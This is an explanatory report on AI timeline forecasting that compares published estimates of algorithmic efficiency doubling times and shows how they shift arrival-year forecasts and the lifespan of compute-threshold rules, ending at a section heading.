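# Which AI arrival forecasts hold when efficiency doubling times vary

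## What an efficiency doubling time is, and what it means for a conclusion to hold

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how fast the world will change afterwards. In many of the best-known forecasts, they estimate how much computation it would take to train a system with some ability, then project when a developer will be able to afford that much. The projection depends heavily on how quickly researchers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Forecasters usually express this speed as an efficiency doubling time (or halving time), the time better algorithms take to halve the computation needed for a fixed capability. They often treat it as a constant. Published estimates range from about two months to well over a year, so it matters which forecasts would stay the same whichever estimate is right.

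### Physical compute and effective compute

A developer trains a modern AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year.

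Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets from each computing operation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one algorithm as twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later, its researchers have found methods that reach the same result with a quarter of the compute, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so efficiency has risen 4x. The laboratory also builds a bigger cluster and uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP on its next model, a 5x increase that is the only part of the growth visible from counting chips and running hours. Matching that run with the older methods would take 5 × 10^25 × 4 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so effective compute has grown 20x in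 the year.

Orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, make the arithmetic easier because multiplying factors means adding their OOMs. A factor of five is 0.70 OOM and a factor of four is 0.60, so the laboratory's year comes to 1.30 OOM. In an early calculation of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, multiplied a 300,000x increase in the physical compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25x gain in efficiency, giving a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. The compute gap is the additional effective compute, in OOM, needed to get from today's models to a given milestone.

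The word "worth" in the laboratory example is accurate only if an efficiency gain is the same size on a small run as on a large one. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, describes a hypothetical innovation that saves 2x on a model with 10^5 parameters and 10x on a model with 10^15. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Developers who kept scaling up at the frontier gained by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers gained far less. Ho and colleagues warn that their own trend implies a 22,000x gain from 2014 to 2023, although they never directly observe even a 10,000x gain in their data.

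*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that effective compute depends on which performance metric the analyst picks, and that it is harder to measure than physical compute. A single doubling time also combines two kinds of progress that may run at different speeds: frontier progress, which reaches new capabilities, and catch-up progress, which reproduces existing ones with less compute. *GATE* lists all these problems except the choice of metric, but still uses effective compute, partly because major laboratories plan with it. That seems reasonable, provided the doubling time isn't treated as a constant.

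### From months to yearly growth

If efficiency has a doubling time of T months, it doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. One doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude (OOM), so efficiency grows by 0.301 × 12/T OOM a year.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | OOM a year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 0.15 | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 1.6x | 0.20 | 5.0 years |
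| 12 months | 2x | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 1.7 years |
| 3 months | 16x | 1.20 | 10 months |
| 2 months | 64x | 1.81 | 6.6 months |

An efficiency doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Efficiency that grows 3x a year doubles every 7.6 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates that rate with a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. At 60x, efficiency doubles every 2.0 months.

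An error of one month in the doubling time barely changes the yearly efficiency gain at the slow end of the range but changes it greatly at the fast end. Shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 18 adds 0.05 OOM a year. Shortening it from 3 months to 2 adds 0.60 OOM, as much as the entire yearly gain with a 6-month doubling time.

In this report, the slow case is an efficiency doubling time of 18 months, the central case is 6 months and the fast case is 3 months. Two stress cases fall outside this range: no further efficiency gains, and a doubling every 2 months.

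### Milestones that share a name

A timeline is a forecast of when some milestone will arrive. The milestone that draws the most attention is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered his foundation's definition took it to mean something much smaller, perhaps because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four published definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. One of the four covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and such AI arguably already exists.

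To make numerical forecasts, forecasters have to define transformative AI as something they can measure, and their definitions differ. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimates training requirements by comparison with the human brain, concerns a single trained model. According to Epoch AI's summary, many copies of that model would together have an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* narrows the idea to systems that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology.

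The definition of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is no more settled. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding one, under which the system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's median year was 2050, conditional on arrival before 2100. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, uses a less demanding definition, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives that a 50% chance by 2034. The gap between 2034 and 2050 is partly disagreement about AI and partly a difference in definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, observes that the "AGI 2027" prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry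 review, comes with no definition, and asks how anyone will score it.

Wording alone can change a survey's forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine-learning researchers, distinguishes high-level machine intelligence (unaided AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers) from full automation of labour (machines that could do the same for any occupation). The two sound nearly identical, but the group's December 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

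Takeoff duration is the time between an early milestone of automation and a much later one, and it means little until the forecaster names both. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, so Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. The AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), measures from an AI that can replace a laboratory's whole coding staff to one that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin between the best humans and the median professional. These forecasters could therefore agree on every future event and still report three different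 takeoff durations.

### Testing one input, then all of them

A conclusion is robust if it stays true at every efficiency doubling time in the credible range, under stated assumptions about the other inputs. How useful it is to call a conclusion robust depends on those assumptions.

One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the rest at their best guesses. A harder test changes all the inputs together. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a forecast claims a milestone will arrive within 15 years. The best guesses are a compute gap of 6 OOM, physical compute growth of 0.5 OOM a year, and an efficiency doubling time of 6 months, which adds about 0.6 OOM a year. The wait is then 6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 5.4 years. But the gap might be as large as 10 OOM, physical growth as low as 0.1 OOM a year, and the doubling time as long as 18 months.

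| Compute gap (OOM) | Physical growth (OOM a year) | Doubling time | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 months | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 18 months | 8.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 6 months | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6 months | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 18 months | 14.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6 months | 14.2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 18 months | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 18 months | 33.3 |

The claim holds with more than five years to spare when any single input changes. It fails when physical growth and efficiency gains are both slow, even with the smaller gap, because fast growth in either one can close the gap in time, but little else can.

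Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to explain the problem with varying one input at a time. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube with the best guess at its centre, this kind of test reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. With ten inputs, it leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored. They suggest that modellers still use it because any change in the result has an obvious cause, and because a full test may give an inconveniently wide range of results. Testing a few hand-picked scenarios is a partial remedy. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a methodological review, notes that scenarios change several inputs at once, but they still sample only a few points and don't show which input changed the result.

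The headline figure from Davidson's takeoff model changes under the harder test. With every input at its best guess, takeoff lasts about 5 years. When he drew all the inputs at random from their ranges thousands of times, the median fell to about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Part of the fall came from inputs that cannot take extreme values together. If AGI turns out to need little compute, the distance to it cannot also be enormous.

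Some corners of the cube are therefore less likely than they look, and others are more likely. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that efficiency gains depend on scaling up compute, a shortage of chips or power would slow growth in both compute and efficiency. The combination under which the 15-year claim failed would then be more likely than it looks.

### Four kinds of claim

The doubling time affects different kinds of forecast differently. The simplest kind gives a date. With the 6 OOM gap and physical compute growing steadily by 0.5 OOM a year, the wait is 8.6 years in the slow case, 5.4 in the central case and 3.5 in the fast case, so a forecast of a specific year is unlikely to hold across all three. The wait varies by a factor of only 2.4 while the doubling time varies sixfold, because physical compute grows at the same rate in every case.

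The probability of arrival by a given date depends less on the efficiency doubling time when the date is far off. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year that matches a given probability and others for the probability that matches a given year. If the compute gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 12 OOM, and physical growth is again 0.5 OOM a year, the chance of arrival within 5 years is 15% in the slow case, 35% in the central case and 65% in the fast case. Within 20 years it is 100% in all three, but this agreement depends on the assumptions about the gap and physical growth. If physical growth is only 0.1 OOM a year, the chance of arrival within 20 years in the slow case drops to 40%.

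Claims about the order of events can be even more robust. If one milestone needs less effective compute than another, it comes first at every doubling time, and only the interval between them changes. But the order can depend on the doubling time when one of the events follows a fixed schedule. A chip factory that takes four years to build would open before the 6 OOM milestone in the slow and central cases and after it in the fast case.

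Claims about how long a policy will stay useful are the most sensitive to the doubling time. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, the rule catches that capability until efficiency has improved tenfold, which takes 5 years in the slow case, 1.7 years in the central case and 10 months in the fast case. A sixfold change in the doubling time therefore changes the answer sixfold. Growth in physical compute does not reduce this effect, because a developer with a larger cluster need not use all of it. The relevant rate is also the catch-up rate, which may be faster than the frontier rate that determines arrival dates. A regulator can lower the threshold in response, but *The Closing Window* argues that this no longer reaches the people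 who would train the dangerous model once a small, unmonitored cluster is enough to train it.

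## How fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how wide the credible range is

Developers know how many chips they run and for how long, but researchers have to infer how efficient an algorithm is, usually by comparing how much compute models of different ages needed to reach the same result. Published rates have risen from a doubling of efficiency every 16 months in 2020 to one every 2 or 3 months in some recent work. Much of that rise comes from changes in what researchers measured.

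### The first estimates came from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Cotra used this rate as a reference point for her 2020 forecast. Hernandez and Brown also found much faster progress in translation. According to Ho and colleagues, a 2017 translation model matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute, a doubling about every 6 months.

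Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the 16-month figure depends on choosing AlexNet's performance as the target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer designs save little. But it might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a target close to the best current result, in which case nearly all the progress is credited to newer algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the pace could vary about tenfold with the choice of target.

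"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" estimates efficiency gains without choosing a target accuracy. It fits one equation to more than a hundred published classifiers, in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. The logarithm of effective compute rises linearly with the year and with the logarithm of physical compute. Dividing the year coefficient by the compute coefficient gives the extra compute that a year of new algorithms is worth. The resulting estimate is that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a yearly gain of 1.4x to 8x, so the range is wide even without a target accuracy.

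### From a scaling law to a doubling time

In 2024 Ho and colleagues extended this approach to language models, and their estimate is still the one that most forecasters start from. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. They began with a scaling law, an equation that links the loss L to the number of adjustable parameters in the model (N) and the amount of training text (D):

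L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the error from too small a model and the third is the error from too little text, so they shrink as N and D grow, respectively. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from data.

This equation has no place for better algorithms, so they added one. They assumed that a year of progress works exactly as if the model and the dataset had each grown by some fixed percentage:

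N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y0))

Here Y is the date of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and n and d are yearly growth rates. With N_eff and D_eff in place of N and D, the loss falls over time even if nobody builds a bigger model. Fitting the equation to models of many sizes and dates gives n and d.

A quantity that grows at rate n doubles every ln 2 / n years. That gives a doubling time for effective parameters, T_N, and in the same way one for effective data, T_D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

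1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The study gathered about 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, each with a published loss on one of a few standard text collections, and kept at most three from any one paper. It then compared around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same interval in round numbers, 2–6x a year, based on a 2024 study.

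The interval is much wider when the form of the equation is also uncertain. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation moved the median doubling time only to 7.8 months but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or efficiency gains of 256x to 1.6x a year. The ten versions fit the old data about equally well but give very different rates.

They tested only crudely whether the rate is constant, by letting it differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was usually a little faster after that year, and much faster when the year was 2017. They caution that they have too little data to rule out smaller changes in speed.

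The equation also assumes that every laboratory has the same algorithmic quality on a given date. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that reviews the literature. He describes researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some algorithmic gains to compute and underestimates progress. If laboratories that are short of compute work harder on efficiency, the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill's correction could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, which would lengthen the 8.4-month doubling time to about six years. Epoch AI has also recalculated the study's interval with newer data, and it now runs from 1.5x to 64x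 a year.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Data that end in 2023, and measure only how well models predict text, can't settle how fast efficiency is improving now. Newer studies use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, but models soon get nearly everything right on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them compare models that share no benchmark. They then wrote each model's capability C in terms of its training compute F:

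C = k × log F + b

The number k is how much capability improves when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that share a recipe but differ in size. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which means efficiency doubled every 4.6 months.

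The reported range around this figure, 1x to 50x a year, comes from placing three confidence intervals end to end rather than from a single interval.

| Family used to estimate k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5x | 2–10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 4x | 1–10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20x | 7–50x |

The bottom of the range comes from LLaMA 2 and the top from LLaMA 3.1. (Epoch AI's later summary starts the range at 2x, but the paper starts it at 1x, which means no gain.) In the LLaMA 3.1 family, extra compute raised capability less, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. The researchers say they are more suspicious of this family than of the other two but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimates are 4x and 5x, and neither interval goes above 10x. They also calculated the rate using the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable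 models, and got 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x.

A much faster estimate came out a few weeks later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) divided an index of ten benchmarks into levels five points apart. For each level, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates, without using a scaling law. The median slope across levels was 16x a year, a doubling every 3 months. A mean across levels, weighted by his own judgement, was 57x a year, a doubling about every 2 months.

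The individual slopes vary widely. The gain was 2.1x a year at level 50, based on only two models, and about 30,000x at level 45. The second figure is so high largely because Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. One commenter on the essay argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the whole result, so Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16x and the mean fell to 44x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Because the median held steady, it deserves more trust than the headline figure.

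After weighing other work, Scher estimated that algorithms become 20x more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. He therefore predicted that by 29 September 2026, some model trained with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would match a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The commenter, who had argued with Scher at length about whether the method worked, declined his offer of a bet but forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a gain of about 13x, not far from Scher's 20x.

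In Epoch AI's essay, Ho estimates progress at about 10x a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says this is a rough judgment that could change from day to day. As an example that needs little statistics, he notes that the small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test after using the same amount of training compute, which suggests a gain of 2–5x a year.

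Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the largest dataset, 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5x increase in compute, a doubling roughly every 7 months. On a mathematics benchmark the increase was 11x, a doubling about every 6 months. They also found that some companies use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers, which supports Whitfill's objection to treating all laboratories alike.

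Mertens and colleagues find that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance among the most capable models, and that its growth alone could explain the whole improvement at the frontier. This conflicts with the Rosetta Stone paper, in which frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year and better algorithms would have supplied about 0.3 of those points with no extra compute. Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of models. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a 5,000-fold jump in compute in under two years, even though the compute of the largest models was growing about 5x a year. Starting with a larger model would leave less of the improvement for compute to explain.

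Estimates of how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient still differed by about a factor of ten in October 2026, when Tadepalli (2026) reviewed them for a model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. No other input to his model is as disputed.

### Why the estimates differ

Catch-up progress is probably faster than frontier progress because developers who are catching up can use the models that got there first. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. Frontier developers cannot get this gain because they have no better model to learn from. Followers also benefit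 from knowing that a result is possible.

The difference appears within a single study by Mertens and colleagues. Shared progress was 7.5x, but the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold once small developers were included. Over the roughly 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, efficiency by these two measures doubled about every 4.6 and 2 months, respectively. The 8,000-fold figure depends on the single most compute-efficient model in the dataset, so one wrong estimate of its compute could change the figure a lot. Even the 4.6-month doubling is much faster than the shared rate, and the 2-month doubling is close to Scher's mean.

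Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher included them, reasoning that developers will always use existing models to train new ones. Excluding them suits arrival forecasts, which need the frontier rate, and including them suits compute thresholds, which need the catch-up rate.

The estimates also differ in how much of the training process they cover. The 8.4-month figure is for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which then turns the model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI cites one estimate that the first reasoning models were worth about 10x more pre-training compute on some benchmarks. The only yearly rate it lists for post-training is 3x, an informal figure from Anthropic. Multiplying that by 3x for pre-training gives 9x, close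 to Ho's best guess of 10x, but the match is weak evidence because Anthropic's figure has no stated reasoning.

Reasoning models also complicate any trend measured over a short period, because developers switched to them only once. If a single tenfold gain falls within a two-year window, it raises the measured rate by a factor of about 3.2 a year (the square root of ten), and the next two years will not see the same boost unless somebody finds another improvement as large. These models also use much more compute to answer each question. Scher scored them at their highest reasoning setting and did not count that compute, arguing that the cost of a task is usually too small to matter to someone intent on causing harm. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means some of the efficiency gain he measured comes from shifting compute from training to use.

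Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues on a different quantity, the price of running a model. They found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5–10x a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about 3x a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists this 3x alongside the 8-month doubling for pre-training and a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three imply doubling times of 6 to 8 months. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the first is about running models, the second is about pre-training, and the third is an informed guess.

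The difficulty of the target still matters, as it did for AlexNet. Scher reports two studies in which prices fell faster at higher levels of capability. His own capability levels show no clear pattern, since the noise in each line is larger than any effect of difficulty. Efficiency also appears to improve faster than it really does if developers tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks or if the questions leak into the training data. Ho suspects that this makes the estimates slightly too high.

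Some of the gains may not be algorithmic. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of them came from better training data, although he sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by comparing two upgrades, one from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo 2, a much newer model, and the other from a 2019 collection of web pages to a far larger and better filtered one. The data upgrade helped more, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important. The statistical estimates can't separate the effects of data and algorithms. For a forecaster, it makes little difference which of them reduces the compute requirement, except that the two may respond differently when compute stops growing.

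### Gains that appear only at large scale

That exception matters because of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who trained small language models with and without particular inventions of the past decade and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than 2x. Together, the tested inventions cut it by 7.9x, rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separate gains, because they partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76x, whereas the trend in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies 22,000x.

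They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, at increasing sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took a larger run. Projected up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage grows to 352x. Multiplying this by 3.7x from a better balance between model size and training text, and 2.6x from everything else, gives a total gain of about 3,360x. That is 2.1x a year, or a doubling every 11 months. The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more as the training run gets bigger.

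A developer who never scaled up would have seen only the 76x gain, which is a doubling about every 21 months over the same eleven years. The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a modern technique. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at 2x. Researchers could therefore measure rapid progress against an old baseline even when developers are making none relative to the models they already have.

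*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an equation for the extreme version, in which a good algorithm is useful only up to the scale of the training run. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, C = A × T. The alternative is C = min(A, T) × T. With A = 1,000 and T = 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 10,000 changes nothing. Raising T to 100 lifts capability to 10,000, and a researcher who divides capability by compute would report a tenfold gain in efficiency even though the algorithms had not changed. If this is close to the truth, efficiency gains would slow whenever compute growth did, and a forecast could not treat the efficiency doubling time as independent of compute growth.

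The evidence for this is only suggestive. Epoch AI points out that the experiments went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP, so the projection to 10^23 covers five orders of magnitude. A small error in the measured slopes would become large over that range. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Another possible explanation for the result is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large runs because everyone was building larger runs, and they might have found others if compute had been scarce.

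### Which disagreements are real

The 22,000x and 3,360x figures both estimate how much the efficiency of pre-training rose between 2012 and 2023. They differ by a factor of 6.5, and imply doubling times of 8.4 and 11 months respectively. Researchers could settle the difference by running the comparison at larger scales. Whitfill's objection concerns the same quantity.

An appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper uses nearly the same method that gave Scher 16–57x, but it gets about 10x, with results from 2x to 400x. The researchers considered this estimate too unreliable to put in the main text. Scher fairly replied that the paper's main method relied on only 12 models to estimate k. The two versions of the shared method use different benchmark indexes and noisy estimates of compute, so the gap between 10x and 16x is not surprising.

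Scher's figure and the 2024 study's 8.4-month estimate could both be right, because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly others reproduced existing capabilities between 2023 and 2025, including some post-training gains, while the 2024 study measured the pre-training efficiency of published models over a decade. Much of the 3x to 60x range in *The Closing Window* comes from this difference in what was measured.

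### Choosing the cases

The table converts the main estimates to doubling times, using the formula from the previous section.

| Source | Quantity | Yearly gain | Doubling time | Interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers matching AlexNet | 1.7x | 16 months | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5x | 9 months | 4–25 months |
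| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training, projected from experiments | 2.1x | 11 months | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 2.7x | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5x | 7 months | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on benchmarks | 6x | 4.6 months | 2.1 months to no gain |
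| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10x | 3.6 months | 2.1–12 months (80%) |
| Scher, median | Catch-up | 16x | 3 months | not given |
| Scher, overall view | Catch-up | 20x | 2.8 months | 1.6–12 months (80%) |
| Scher, weighted mean | Catch-up | 57x | 2.1 months | not given |

The central case assumes that efficiency doubles every 6 months, or grows 4x a year. This is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between the 2.7x that Ho and colleagues measured for pre-training and the 6x that the later team measured for frontier models. It also matches Amodei's guess and is close to the shared rate in Mertens and colleagues' data. It is somewhat cautious for 2026. The 10x in Epoch AI's essay is nearer to the fast case, so a reader who trusts that essay most should give the fast case's results more weight than the central case's.

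The slow case, 18 months, is just above the 17.6-month slow end of the 2024 study's pooled interval and close to the 21 months that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for a developer who stays small. The fast case, 3 months, is Scher's median and equals 16x a year. As a frontier rate, that is faster than both of the Rosetta Stone paper's central estimates, 6x and 9x a year, so the fast case is a more demanding test for claims about arrival than for claims about imitation.

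The first stress case, no further gains, represents three possibilities that the slow case misses: the lower limit for LLaMA 2; Whitfill's most severe correction, which leaves gains of about 1.1x a year; and a halt in compute growth if new algorithms help only at larger scales. The second stress case, a doubling every 2 months, covers Scher's weighted mean and the 8,000-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found among all developers.

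Among the current central estimates, Scher's overall view is slightly faster than the fast case, while his weighted mean and the 20x a year from using LLaMA 3.1 alone are well beyond it. The intervals around other estimates also extend past the three cases, up to 50x a year for both the Rosetta Stone paper and Epoch AI's essay. Scher's upper limit of 200x a year, a doubling every 1.6 months, is outside even the stress case. Efficiency could perhaps grow that fast for a few months, but the pace seems unlikely to last. After three years at that rate, the work of a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what a typical notable model used in 2023.

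## How a doubling time becomes an arrival year

To turn an efficiency doubling time into an arrival year, a forecaster also needs the compute gap and the growth rate of physical compute. The slower physical compute grows, the more the arrival year depends on the doubling time.

### The arrival formula

Suppose the compute gap to a milestone is G OOM, physical compute grows by p OOM a year and efficiency grows by e OOM a year. After t years, effective compute has grown by (p + e) × t OOM. The milestone arrives when this growth equals the gap:

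years to the milestone = G / (p + e)

If efficiency doubles every T months, e is 3.61/T.

Epoch AI used the same rule in a 2023 forecast of transformative AI. For each future year, it multiplied algorithmic efficiency by spending on the largest training run and by operations per dollar. The forecast arrival year is the first when the product exceeds an estimated requirement. Spending times operations per dollar is physical compute, so p is the sum of their growth rates. If spending grows 3x a year (0.48 OOM) and chips deliver 1.49x as many operations per dollar each year (0.17 OOM), physical compute grows by 0.65 OOM, or about 4.5x, a year. Chips may keep improving after spending stops growing.

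The table applies the formula to illustrative gaps of 5 and 10 OOM, which are not estimates of the distance to transformative AI. Physical compute grows either 4x a year, a little below the recent trend, or 1.25x a year. The lower rate is roughly what better chips alone would add if spending stayed flat. In the documentation for its GATE model, Epoch AI assumes by default that the computation a dollar buys initially grows 27.5% a year.

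| Compute gap | Physical growth | Slow case (18 months) | Central case (6 months) | Fast case (3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOM | 4x a year | 6.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 5 OOM | 1.25x a year | 16.8 years | 7.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 OOM | 4x a year | 12.5 years | 8.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 OOM | 1.25x a year | 33.6 years | 14.3 years | 7.7 years |

When physical compute grows 4x a year, a sixfold change in the efficiency doubling time changes the wait by a factor of about 2.3. When it grows 1.25x a year, the factor is 4.4. Counting from late 2026, a 5 OOM gap would close between 2029 and 2033 with fast hardware growth and between 2030 and 2043 with slow growth. A hardware slowdown therefore widens the range of arrival dates, mostly by delaying arrival in the case where efficiency doubles slowly.

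Doubling the gap doubles the time needed to close it in every column. An error in the gap therefore changes the time to arrival by the same proportion, while an error in the efficiency doubling time changes it by a smaller proportion because hardware growth closes part of the gap.

### How much an error in the doubling time matters

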